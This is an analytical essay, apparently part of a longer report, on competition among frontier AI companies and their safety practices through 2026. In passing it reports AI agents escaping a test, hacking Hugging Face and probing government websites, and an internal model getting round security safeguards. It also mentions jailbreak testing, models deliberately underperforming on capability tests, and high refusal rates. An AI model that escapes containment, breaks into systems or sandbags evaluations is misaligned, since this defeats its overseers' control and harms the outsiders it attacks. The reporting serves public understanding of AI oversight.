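Anthropic attracts staff from its rivals. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. The figure does not show why they moved, and they may have been drawn by shares in a fast-growing company rather than by safety. Jan Leike, who complained publicly about safety at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, is a clearer case of someone moving because of safety.

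How these moves affect the company people leave is less clear. OpenAI might improve its practices to keep its remaining safety researchers. It might also find it easier to release models early once the people most likely to object have gone, as some employees hoped in 2024. Amodei's claim that other companies responded to his recruits would partly settle this if outsiders could check it, but he doesn't name the companies or the practices.

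### What customers pay for

Businesses want AI models that follow instructions, protect confidential data and do not invent facts. A developer that works on these problems makes its product safer and easier to sell. But customers also want capable models. In *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, Goldman (2026) attributes Anthropic's rapid growth partly to demand for its coding models. Anthropic's growth slowed later in the year when its models compared less well with rivals', although its reputation for safety had not obviously changed.

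Caution can also make a model less useful. OpenAI (2025) tested two Claude models on questions designed to reveal invented facts, and the models refused to answer as many as 70% of them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. A law firm might prefer the more cautious models, while an advertising agency might prefer those that answer more often.

A company that buys an AI model has even less reason to pay for protection against biological weapons. These safeguards mostly protect other people, and they may block a legitimate biologist's ordinary questions. Customers therefore reward safety mainly where a failure would hurt them.

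### A comparison with airlines

Financial pressure seems to affect safety even in the airline industry, where customers have an obvious interest in it. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, especially among the smaller airlines. This correlation doesn't show that low profits cause accidents, since poor management could cause both.

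US airlines competed harder after the government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, but this did not make flying more dangerous overall, and accident rates kept falling. The government still certified aircraft, inspected airlines and investigated crashes, so airlines had to meet minimum legal safety standards, which AI companies mostly lack.

Airline passengers also suffer directly when safety fails, while AI customers bear only some of the harm. A leak of a client's data hurts the customer, but help with a biological weapon mainly hurts outsiders. Vehicle inspections are a better comparison for harms to outsiders, because drivers want their cars to pass and other people breathe the exhaust. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby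 passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both relaxed some external safeguards for the tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but generally worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

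Outsiders learned things from the exchange that neither company would necessarily have published about itself, but there is little sign that it changed any model. The companies tested models that were already public, so the results could not delay their release. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the two reports came out and said the new model had improved on several of the weaknesses, but credited its own training methods. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings "generally align with our own active research priorities".

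The companies later tried to go further. The Information reported in September 2026 that they had nearly agreed to test each other's models (*OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*). *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that they reached the contract stage before abandoning the deal for unknown reasons.

Ehsan suggests some reasons why such a deal is difficult. A tester learns where a rival's model fails and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning from a competitor would also be damaging evidence in court if the company that received it released the model anyway. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said "the liability in that case would be enormous". That liability would make a warning hard to ignore, which is good for safety, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason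 to avoid receiving one. A law requiring every company to take part would remove the advantage of staying out.

### What the AI Safety Index shows

If good practice spreads, the other companies should be catching up with the leader. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, has published four sets of scores since the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Its panels grade companies on matters such as testing, safety policies and openness, and convert the grades to a scale on which 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F:

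| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
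| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

During 2025 the scores moved roughly as Amodei would predict. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all improved, and OpenAI narrowed its gap with Anthropic from 0.81 to 0.36. But by July 2026 all three had slipped slightly, and xAI had fallen below its first score. Meta was the only company to improve in that period. xAI still raised money despite its low grades, so investors evidently did not treat them as a serious problem.

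Small changes in score mean little, because the panel's membership changed and the number of indicators went from 42 to 33, then to 35 and 37. The graders also rely mainly on what companies disclose, so a company can improve its score by publishing more about what it already does. The fall in xAI's score may partly reflect its failure to answer the 2026 survey. The institute has a possible conflict of interest, since its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, though independent reviewers assign the grades.

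Journalists and graders pressed AI companies to be more open about their whistleblowing policies, and the result looks like a small race to the top. OpenAI published its full policy only after journalists revealed that the company restricted what former employees could say. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) reported that, as of July 2025, no other company had published its full policy, and the institute urged others to match OpenAI. By December, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to catch up by sharing details of their policies, and Anthropic had promised to publish its own.

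Anthropic leads a weak field. In July 2026 it received a C+ overall and a D+ for its preparations against existential risk, and that D+ tied for the highest grade in the category.

### What delays have cost

By the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working version of Claude. It kept the model for research and further testing, partly because it feared that a release would set off a race. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November started the race anyway, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic may have given up the lead in consumer chatbots by waiting, though nobody knows whether Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT. The wait postponed the race by a few months at most, because OpenAI was almost ready to release its own chatbot.

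In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed a model that OpenAI planned to let anyone download the following week. He said it needed more safety tests and that the company could not take it back once it was out. As a test, OpenAI trained versions to be as dangerous as possible and concluded that even these did not reach its threshold for high risk. It released two models on August 5. The delay of about three weeks cost little revenue because the models were free. Moonshot AI released a strong free model on the day Altman announced the delay, so OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve its own.

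In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of large technology companies and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic wanted these organisations to fix them before attackers found them. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model could also write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. The US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds.

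Anthropic held back wider sales of its best model for two months while it was growing fast. It may have lost fewer sales than this suggests, because it was short of compute and might have struggled to serve everyone. The announcement also brought it a great deal of attention and strengthened its technical standing. A week later, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model specialised for cybersecurity, to vetted users only. OpenAI had begun vetting users for cybersecurity work in February, so it was extending its own practice as much as following Anthropic's.

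Amodei says that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. The public cases support the narrower claim that companies will accept delays of weeks or months when they can see a specific danger. The companies in these cases usually got something in return, such as better publicity or time to improve the product.

### The Pentagon dispute

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The government cut Anthropic off in February 2026 because it refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the cutoff.

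A rival did take the business, almost at once, but Altman said that OpenAI's agreement excluded the same two uses as Anthropic's limits. After users and some of his own staff criticised the deal, he admitted that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added stronger wording on surveillance. In a leaked memo that Goldman quotes, Amodei called OpenAI's position "safety theater" and many of Altman's statements "straight up lies". Amodei was angry and had just lost the contract, so his description should be read with some caution, but critics outside Anthropic also doubted how much the agreement would prevent.

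Anthropic's refusal won it some customers. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. Goldman reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $19 billion by early March, up 36% in two weeks. The increase of about $5 billion was 25 times the maximum value of the lost contract. Most of it probably came from demand for coding models, which was growing rapidly before the dispute. Anthropic could therefore afford to lose the contract. The supply-chain label was a greater threat, because it could drive away much larger customers.

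The limits Anthropic defended were also narrow. Its model was part of a system that helped the US military choose targets in Iran, according to a Washington Post report that Goldman summarises. When reporters asked Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the model had been used. According to the Future of Life Institute, he maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" despite the refusal.

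### Does the theory excuse racing?

Critics object that any company can use Amodei's argument to justify going faster. If being ahead gives a company influence over safety, it can describe each new model, and the money raised to train the next one, as a contribution to safety. Jacob Coxon's account of his former colleagues at Anthropic fits this objection. The mathematical models also partly support the critics, since in them an extra competitor usually makes the others hurry unless it is unusually cautious. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, wrote in July 2026 that the industry was doing good safety work but that "the capabilities race has become more extreme" (Future of Life Institute).

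Amodei replies that he wants careful companies to set an example, not to hurry to beat careless ones. He expects market forces to make others follow that example. He thinks stopping would not work and would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He now also wants laws that would limit the speed of every company, and someone looking only for an excuse to race would have little reason to support such laws.

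This answers the charge about Amodei's intentions better than the one about effects, because OpenAI has to respond to a stronger Claude model whatever Anthropic meant by releasing it. Amodei also says in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, when a company is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could stay a few months behind, keep publishing its methods and do less to speed up its rivals. Judging by its third-quarter sales, it would probably survive this financially.

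Nobody has measured how much influence Anthropic would lose by trailing its rivals, though this is the evidence the two sides most need. The practices that have spread furthest, published policies and safety research, do not obviously require their originator to have the best model. METR helped spread safety policies without selling a model. Persuading a rival to give up revenue may be harder for a company that is already behind, because it can point to fewer benefits from its own restraint.

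Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. It would then have to explain this to its shareholders and compute suppliers.

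## What happened when the companies called for a joint slowdown?

In 2026 employees and then chief executives of the leading AI companies said publicly that the industry might have to slow down together. Amodei calls this pacing, meaning that capabilities would keep growing, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. By early December OpenAI and Anthropic had each independently held back some training. They had not announced any agreement with each other on how fast to develop AI, and no American law set a limit.

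### The employees' statement

In June 2026 Anthropic published research on recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI. The same month, Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His proposal would bind Anthropic only if the government adopted it.

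The OpenAI agents that escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face in July ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one that was not yet on sale. The agents were looking for models and data that would help them complete the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models around the same time, but those models already had internet access, by design or by mistake.

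Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the incident, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that capabilities might soon grow faster than people could understand or control, and that society might need more time, but that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

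The signatures are good evidence that many people inside the companies think rivalry makes caution harder, but weaker evidence of what most employees think. By one count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by July 28, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. SpaceXAI's staff were absent from the list. Senior people were overrepresented among the signatories, who included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

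Dean Ball, who by late July was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, also signed. In June he had complained that every week of delay reduces the time a company has to recover its costs. That complaint can be reconciled with his signing, because a delay hurts a company much less when its rivals wait too. Ball wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for it "would be negligent".

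OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI's endorsement referred to "some point in the future" when the world might need to pace AI, so it did not oblige the company to change anything that summer. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the wording played down the danger. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks that was the right choice, because it let people who disagree about the size of the risk all sign. The ambiguity also means that the signatures don't show how bad things would have to get before the signatories wanted to slow down.

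### Which companies held back training

OpenAI and Anthropic announced four pauses or delays between August and November:

| Announced | Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | OpenAI | Some work on Astra, a model in development | Astra might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | The Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra |
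| September 25 | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | An internal model had got onto the internet without permission |
| November 30 | Anthropic | The start of training its next model, by at least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment first |

OpenAI's first pause, part of the August slowdown, followed partly from its own written safety policy. The policy requires safeguards for a model at the critical level during development, not only before release. OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026).

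OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, that it was securing its research environments, monitoring more of its models' written reasoning and doing more alignment research. It described the slowdown as temporary. Altman wrote on X that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

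OpenAI paused training in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gives the more specific reason listed in the table, that an internal model had got around security safeguards. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the company's second pause in three months.

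OpenAI made these decisions about its own work without waiting for anyone else. They do not seem to have slowed it for long. On August 28, ten days after announcing that it had slowed down, OpenAI began training the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the slowdown had either ended by then or did not cover that model. By mid-November, OpenAI's best public model was GPT-6.2 Astra, from the line it had paused in August.

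OpenAI also had pressing reasons to stop. Its models had attacked another company, and its failure to keep its agents inside a test was a practical problem as well as a public one. The pauses show that a frontier company will interrupt training after an embarrassing and dangerous failure, even with rivals close behind. They are weaker evidence that it would do so if it only suspected a danger.

### Amodei's three steps

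In early September Pachocki argued that no company should keep scaling at maximum speed. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), he did so on the day OpenAI reported that its AI agents did 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and within days of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further and set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

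People had proposed a slowdown since 2023, but Amodei says it made little sense then because nobody could have said how to use the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous models. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

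His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, working with evaluators, whatever its rivals did. The evaluators check that a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He says this work had started by the end of November. It could let rivals see whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, though it does not slow the company down by itself. In the economists' models, restraint depends heavily on rivals being able to see this.

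The other two steps were proposals. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported slowing down, which is less than promising to do it.

### Are the leaders protecting their lead?

Leading companies that ask for limits invite suspicion that they want to protect their lead. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies bend the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. Sacks was attacking Anthropic's earlier support for state laws, but the same objection applies to a slowdown.

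Whether a speed limit protects the leader depends on how it works. Suppose a company is six months behind. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the company stays just as far behind in capability, but now needs a year to reach the leader's current level. If a rule instead stops any model at a certain level of capability until its safeguards are good enough, the leader must wait while the other company catches up.

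Amodei later proposed a rule of the second kind, which would block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It would bind Anthropic and OpenAI first. His other proposals are more open to Sacks's objection. Mandatory testing, risk assessments and resident evaluators cost roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one, and the expense is negligible for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. How far the objection applies would depend largely on whether small developers were exempt.

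Anthropic's position in September also complicates the charge, because its models were comparing less well with rivals' that quarter and a freeze would not obviously have preserved a lead. A cynic could answer that a company that has lost ground also has reason to want its rivals to slow down. Since a slowdown can serve both leading and trailing companies, a company's motive for proposing one is a poor guide to whether it is a good idea.

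### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit output or hold back better products, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case by promising not to do so. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Court said that Congress had already chosen competition, and that judges could not make an exception on the theory that competition itself was dangerous.

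AI companies would have to make a similar argument. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised each other not to train a more capable model before next summer, they would be restricting output because they thought competing was unsafe. Agreeing on common safety tests would be easier to defend, since competitors in many industries write technical standards together, and courts weigh the benefits against any harm to customers. Each company is also free to slow down on its own. The companies can also lobby together for a law that slows them all, because courts protect joint appeals to government, even by competitors.

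Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The two were probably thinking of different kinds of work. OpenAI did not need a waiver to pause its own training, or to test a rival's models as it had in 2025. A mutual limit on speed, the second step of Amodei's plan, might need one.

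On September 18, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will need more evidence than similar public statements, since the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behavior alone is not enough to suggest a conspiracy. The companies also acted differently that autumn. OpenAI paused after its own accidents, Anthropic delayed a training run two months later, and Google released models faster than before.

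Even if the case fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the pace of AI development with each other. The fear of antitrust law therefore has some basis, though a company could also use it as an excuse for going fast.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department, which then says whether it currently intends to challenge it. Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests and incident reports. It would be less useful for a limit on development speed, because customers could still sue even if the department had sent a favourable letter.

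### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document named after the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA signed, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training frontier models should set up:

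1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including any risk that it will hack other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

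The layers are meant to catch each other's mistakes. If the staff who monitor a model miss something, the internal team may notice, and an outside auditor has less reason than either group to hide it. The board committee can then order a fix. Companies with weak controls would have to do a lot of new work to meet this standard. The signatories included Musk, whose company's staff had not signed the July statement.

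But none of the layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. A company could satisfy its auditor and its board and still train its next model as quickly as its chips allowed. Gan therefore expects the accord to leave the race unchanged, though in his race model extra safety work still lowers the danger somewhat.

The accord is also voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

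Amodei was more favorable, writing in November that the accord had advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord's third layer does resemble them, but an auditor who checks a list of controls may see much less than an evaluator who works in the building every day with an employee's access. Less than two weeks after the antitrust suit, the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, which is the kind of cooperation the law most readily permits. The text acknowledges that Congress or regulators might one day make the measures compulsory.

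### Anthropic delays its next model

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment than the company could then achieve, and better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. He said that no incident, or credible worry about one, had prompted the delay.

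Unlike OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's delay was preventive. The company's safety policy probably did not require it, since Anthropic had no clear lead. The delay is the clearest case so far of a frontier company slowing its next model without a recent accident forcing it to.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI's capability index gives a rough check. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points. Anthropic's latest model, Fable 5.2, had beaten the previous record by five points. If progress is now twice as fast, the delay amounts to about three points, a real sacrifice in a close race but too small to put Anthropic out of it.

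The true cost may be lower, because Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale and it could use the idle chips for customers or for smaller experiments. However, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to safety projects. That is about 2% of the staff LinkedIn listed in July, but they came from the core of its model development, and Anthropic will lose more progress the longer they stay away.

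Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. The effect depends on how quickly one model helps to produce the next. If that takes 90 days, the wait stretches the cycle to 104 days and slows progress by about 13%. If AI shortened the cycle to 14 days, the same wait would halve the speed of progress. However fast the research became, the company could not produce more than 26 generations in a year. The rule therefore does little today and would matter most in the runaway acceleration that worries Amodei. However, Anthropic decides which models count, and it can keep using older models for research during the wait.

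None of this commits Anthropic to delay another model. Amodei described the measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time. He wants a law to cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of frontier development.

Amodei called for a slowdown in his September essay, six weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus, when a reputation for responsibility was useful. He announced the delay 11 days after the shares began trading, when the buyers in the offering had already paid. Nobody has shown that the share sale influenced either date. If it did, the essay is easier to explain as publicity than the delay, because a company gives up nothing by calling for a slowdown until somebody agrees to one, whereas Anthropic gives something up by delaying, whatever the reason for the announcement's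 timing.

Altman and Brockman published their own essay later the same day. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and wanted companies to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The second idea is close to Amodei's pacing rule, so the heads of the two leading companies were now asking for much the same thing. Neither said where the first threshold should be. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, thought the OpenAI essay was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which was about right as a description of what OpenAI had committed to.

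### The releases that autumn

The companies kept releasing new models throughout. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November 17, when Epoch AI published a comparison of it with Fable 5.2.

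The releases are only limited evidence that the companies didn't mean what they had said in September, because a model that goes on sale in November may have finished its main training months before. A slowdown in training that autumn would show up in the releases of 2027. Amodei had also warned that progress would still seem fast under his plan.

Still, Fable 5.2 beat the old trend on Epoch AI's index. A company that wanted to slow the race could have held back finished models as well as future ones, since every strong release pushes rivals to respond. Customers of all three companies would have noticed no slowdown between the September essay and the end of November.

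### Would China catch up?

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that Chinese companies would not join it. This is one reason Amodei rejects a full pause. He says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

By his own figures, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead if the Chinese companies kept their pace. But in September he hoped for an extra year or two of safety work, which is longer than the whole lead. America could not delay that long alone without falling behind, so his plan requires either an understanding with China or something that slows Chinese developers too.

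Amodei's third step is to coordinate with China while continuing to limit exports of advanced chips. The White House made a small start on coordination in September, during a Chinese state visit, when it took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this. A hotline would help after an accident, but it would not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei concedes that verifying such a limit would be much harder than setting up a hotline, because a government could train a model in secret.

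The objection also assumes that Chinese progress would continue unchanged if the American frontier slowed down, but some of it might slow too. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of training their models on its models' answers, and a company that learns this way would have less to copy if the leading models stopped improving. Once followers caught up, they would have to do more of the expensive work themselves. How much this would slow them is uncertain, so a plan that depended on it would be risky.

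China is therefore a weak reason not to attempt a delay of weeks, though it gives strong grounds to doubt that companies or countries acting alone can produce the delay of a year or two that Amodei wants.

### How would anyone measure the speed?

Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure it. The simplest is to count the compute used to train a model, which regulators can estimate from chips and electricity. On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published evidence against relying on this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. He also reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders had usually guessed too high.

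If the government had capped training runs at 10^26 operations, a developer could have obeyed the cap without slowing down much. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer training at the cap could after one year produce a model that would have needed 6 × 10^26 operations with the old methods, and after two years one that would have needed 36 × 10^26.

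California's SB 53 has the same weakness, because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the law counts operations as Kaplan does, many of Anthropic's best models of 2026 fall below that threshold.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to discover better algorithms. Limiting the total compute a company uses for research might therefore slow the company more than capping any single training run. It would also be harder to check, because a company can switch the same chips between serving customers and running experiments.

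The alternative is to measure what models can do. OpenAI's essay of November 30 pointed to perplexity, Pachocki's measure of how well a model predicts text, but scores can't be compared cleanly between companies. Tests of specific abilities could mislead too, because a company could train a model to do badly on them, or a capable model might deliberately underperform. Until the companies share a measure, each could honestly say it was limiting its pace, but nobody could tell whether they were all moving at the same speed.

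### What the bills in Congress would change

If Congress limited the pace of AI development, companies could slow down together without conspiring, and none would lose ground by going first. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, which fits Amodei's view, quoted by Lotz, that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling".

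The bills differ in how much they would do about the race. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That would remove the advantage of skipping tests to reach the market first, but it would not stop a company from using an unapproved model internally to build the next one, which is where Amodei expects the danger to grow.

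The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with speed. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through actions nobody intended. Liability would matter even without a speed limit, because it would make a company bear some of the losses that now fall on other people. The proposal is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.

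Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 lapses with the current Congress, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if the new Congress passed it in its first weeks, those measures would not apply until the summer of 2028, whereas Amodei warned in September about what AI agents might be able to do within a year.

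## How have journalists and company leaders described the rivalry?

Most of what the public knows about this rivalry comes from journalists, court documents and the companies themselves. Reporters were the first to describe several of the hurried releases, including the release of GPT-4o. They have described the rivalry as an arms race, a feud, a prisoner's dilemma, a contest for money and a sales pitch. Each description suggests a different reason companies hurry and a different remedy.

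### An arms race

On January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies have used the race with China to ask for military contracts, data centres and lighter regulation. When the Trump administration invited comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one on using copyrighted work for training. In 2017 Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

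Competition between governments over chips and military AI helps explain American export controls and Trump's reluctance to slow the companies down, but it doesn't explain particular releases well. The people who described the rush to launch GPT-4o blamed Google's conference rather than competition with China.

The race story also assumes that China wants to build general AI. Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy never mentions general AI and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI do say they want to build it, though they have far less money than their American rivals. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, but the article still names Amodei as a key promoter of the race story, so the link does not seem to have protected him from criticism.

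Believing in an arms race should make someone want to speed up AI development, while fearing a loss of control over AI should make them want to slow it down. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) observes that many of the most powerful people in the debate want to believe both stories. Amodei tries to reconcile them by asking for slower development at home and tighter limits on chip exports.

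### A feud between founders

On March 5, 2026, Goldman wrote about the hostility between Amodei and Altman, a week after OpenAI took over the Pentagon work that Anthropic had lost. She mentioned Amodei's leaked memo and noted that Altman had called an Anthropic Super Bowl campaign "clearly dishonest" and that the two men had refused to hold hands for a group photograph with India's prime minister.

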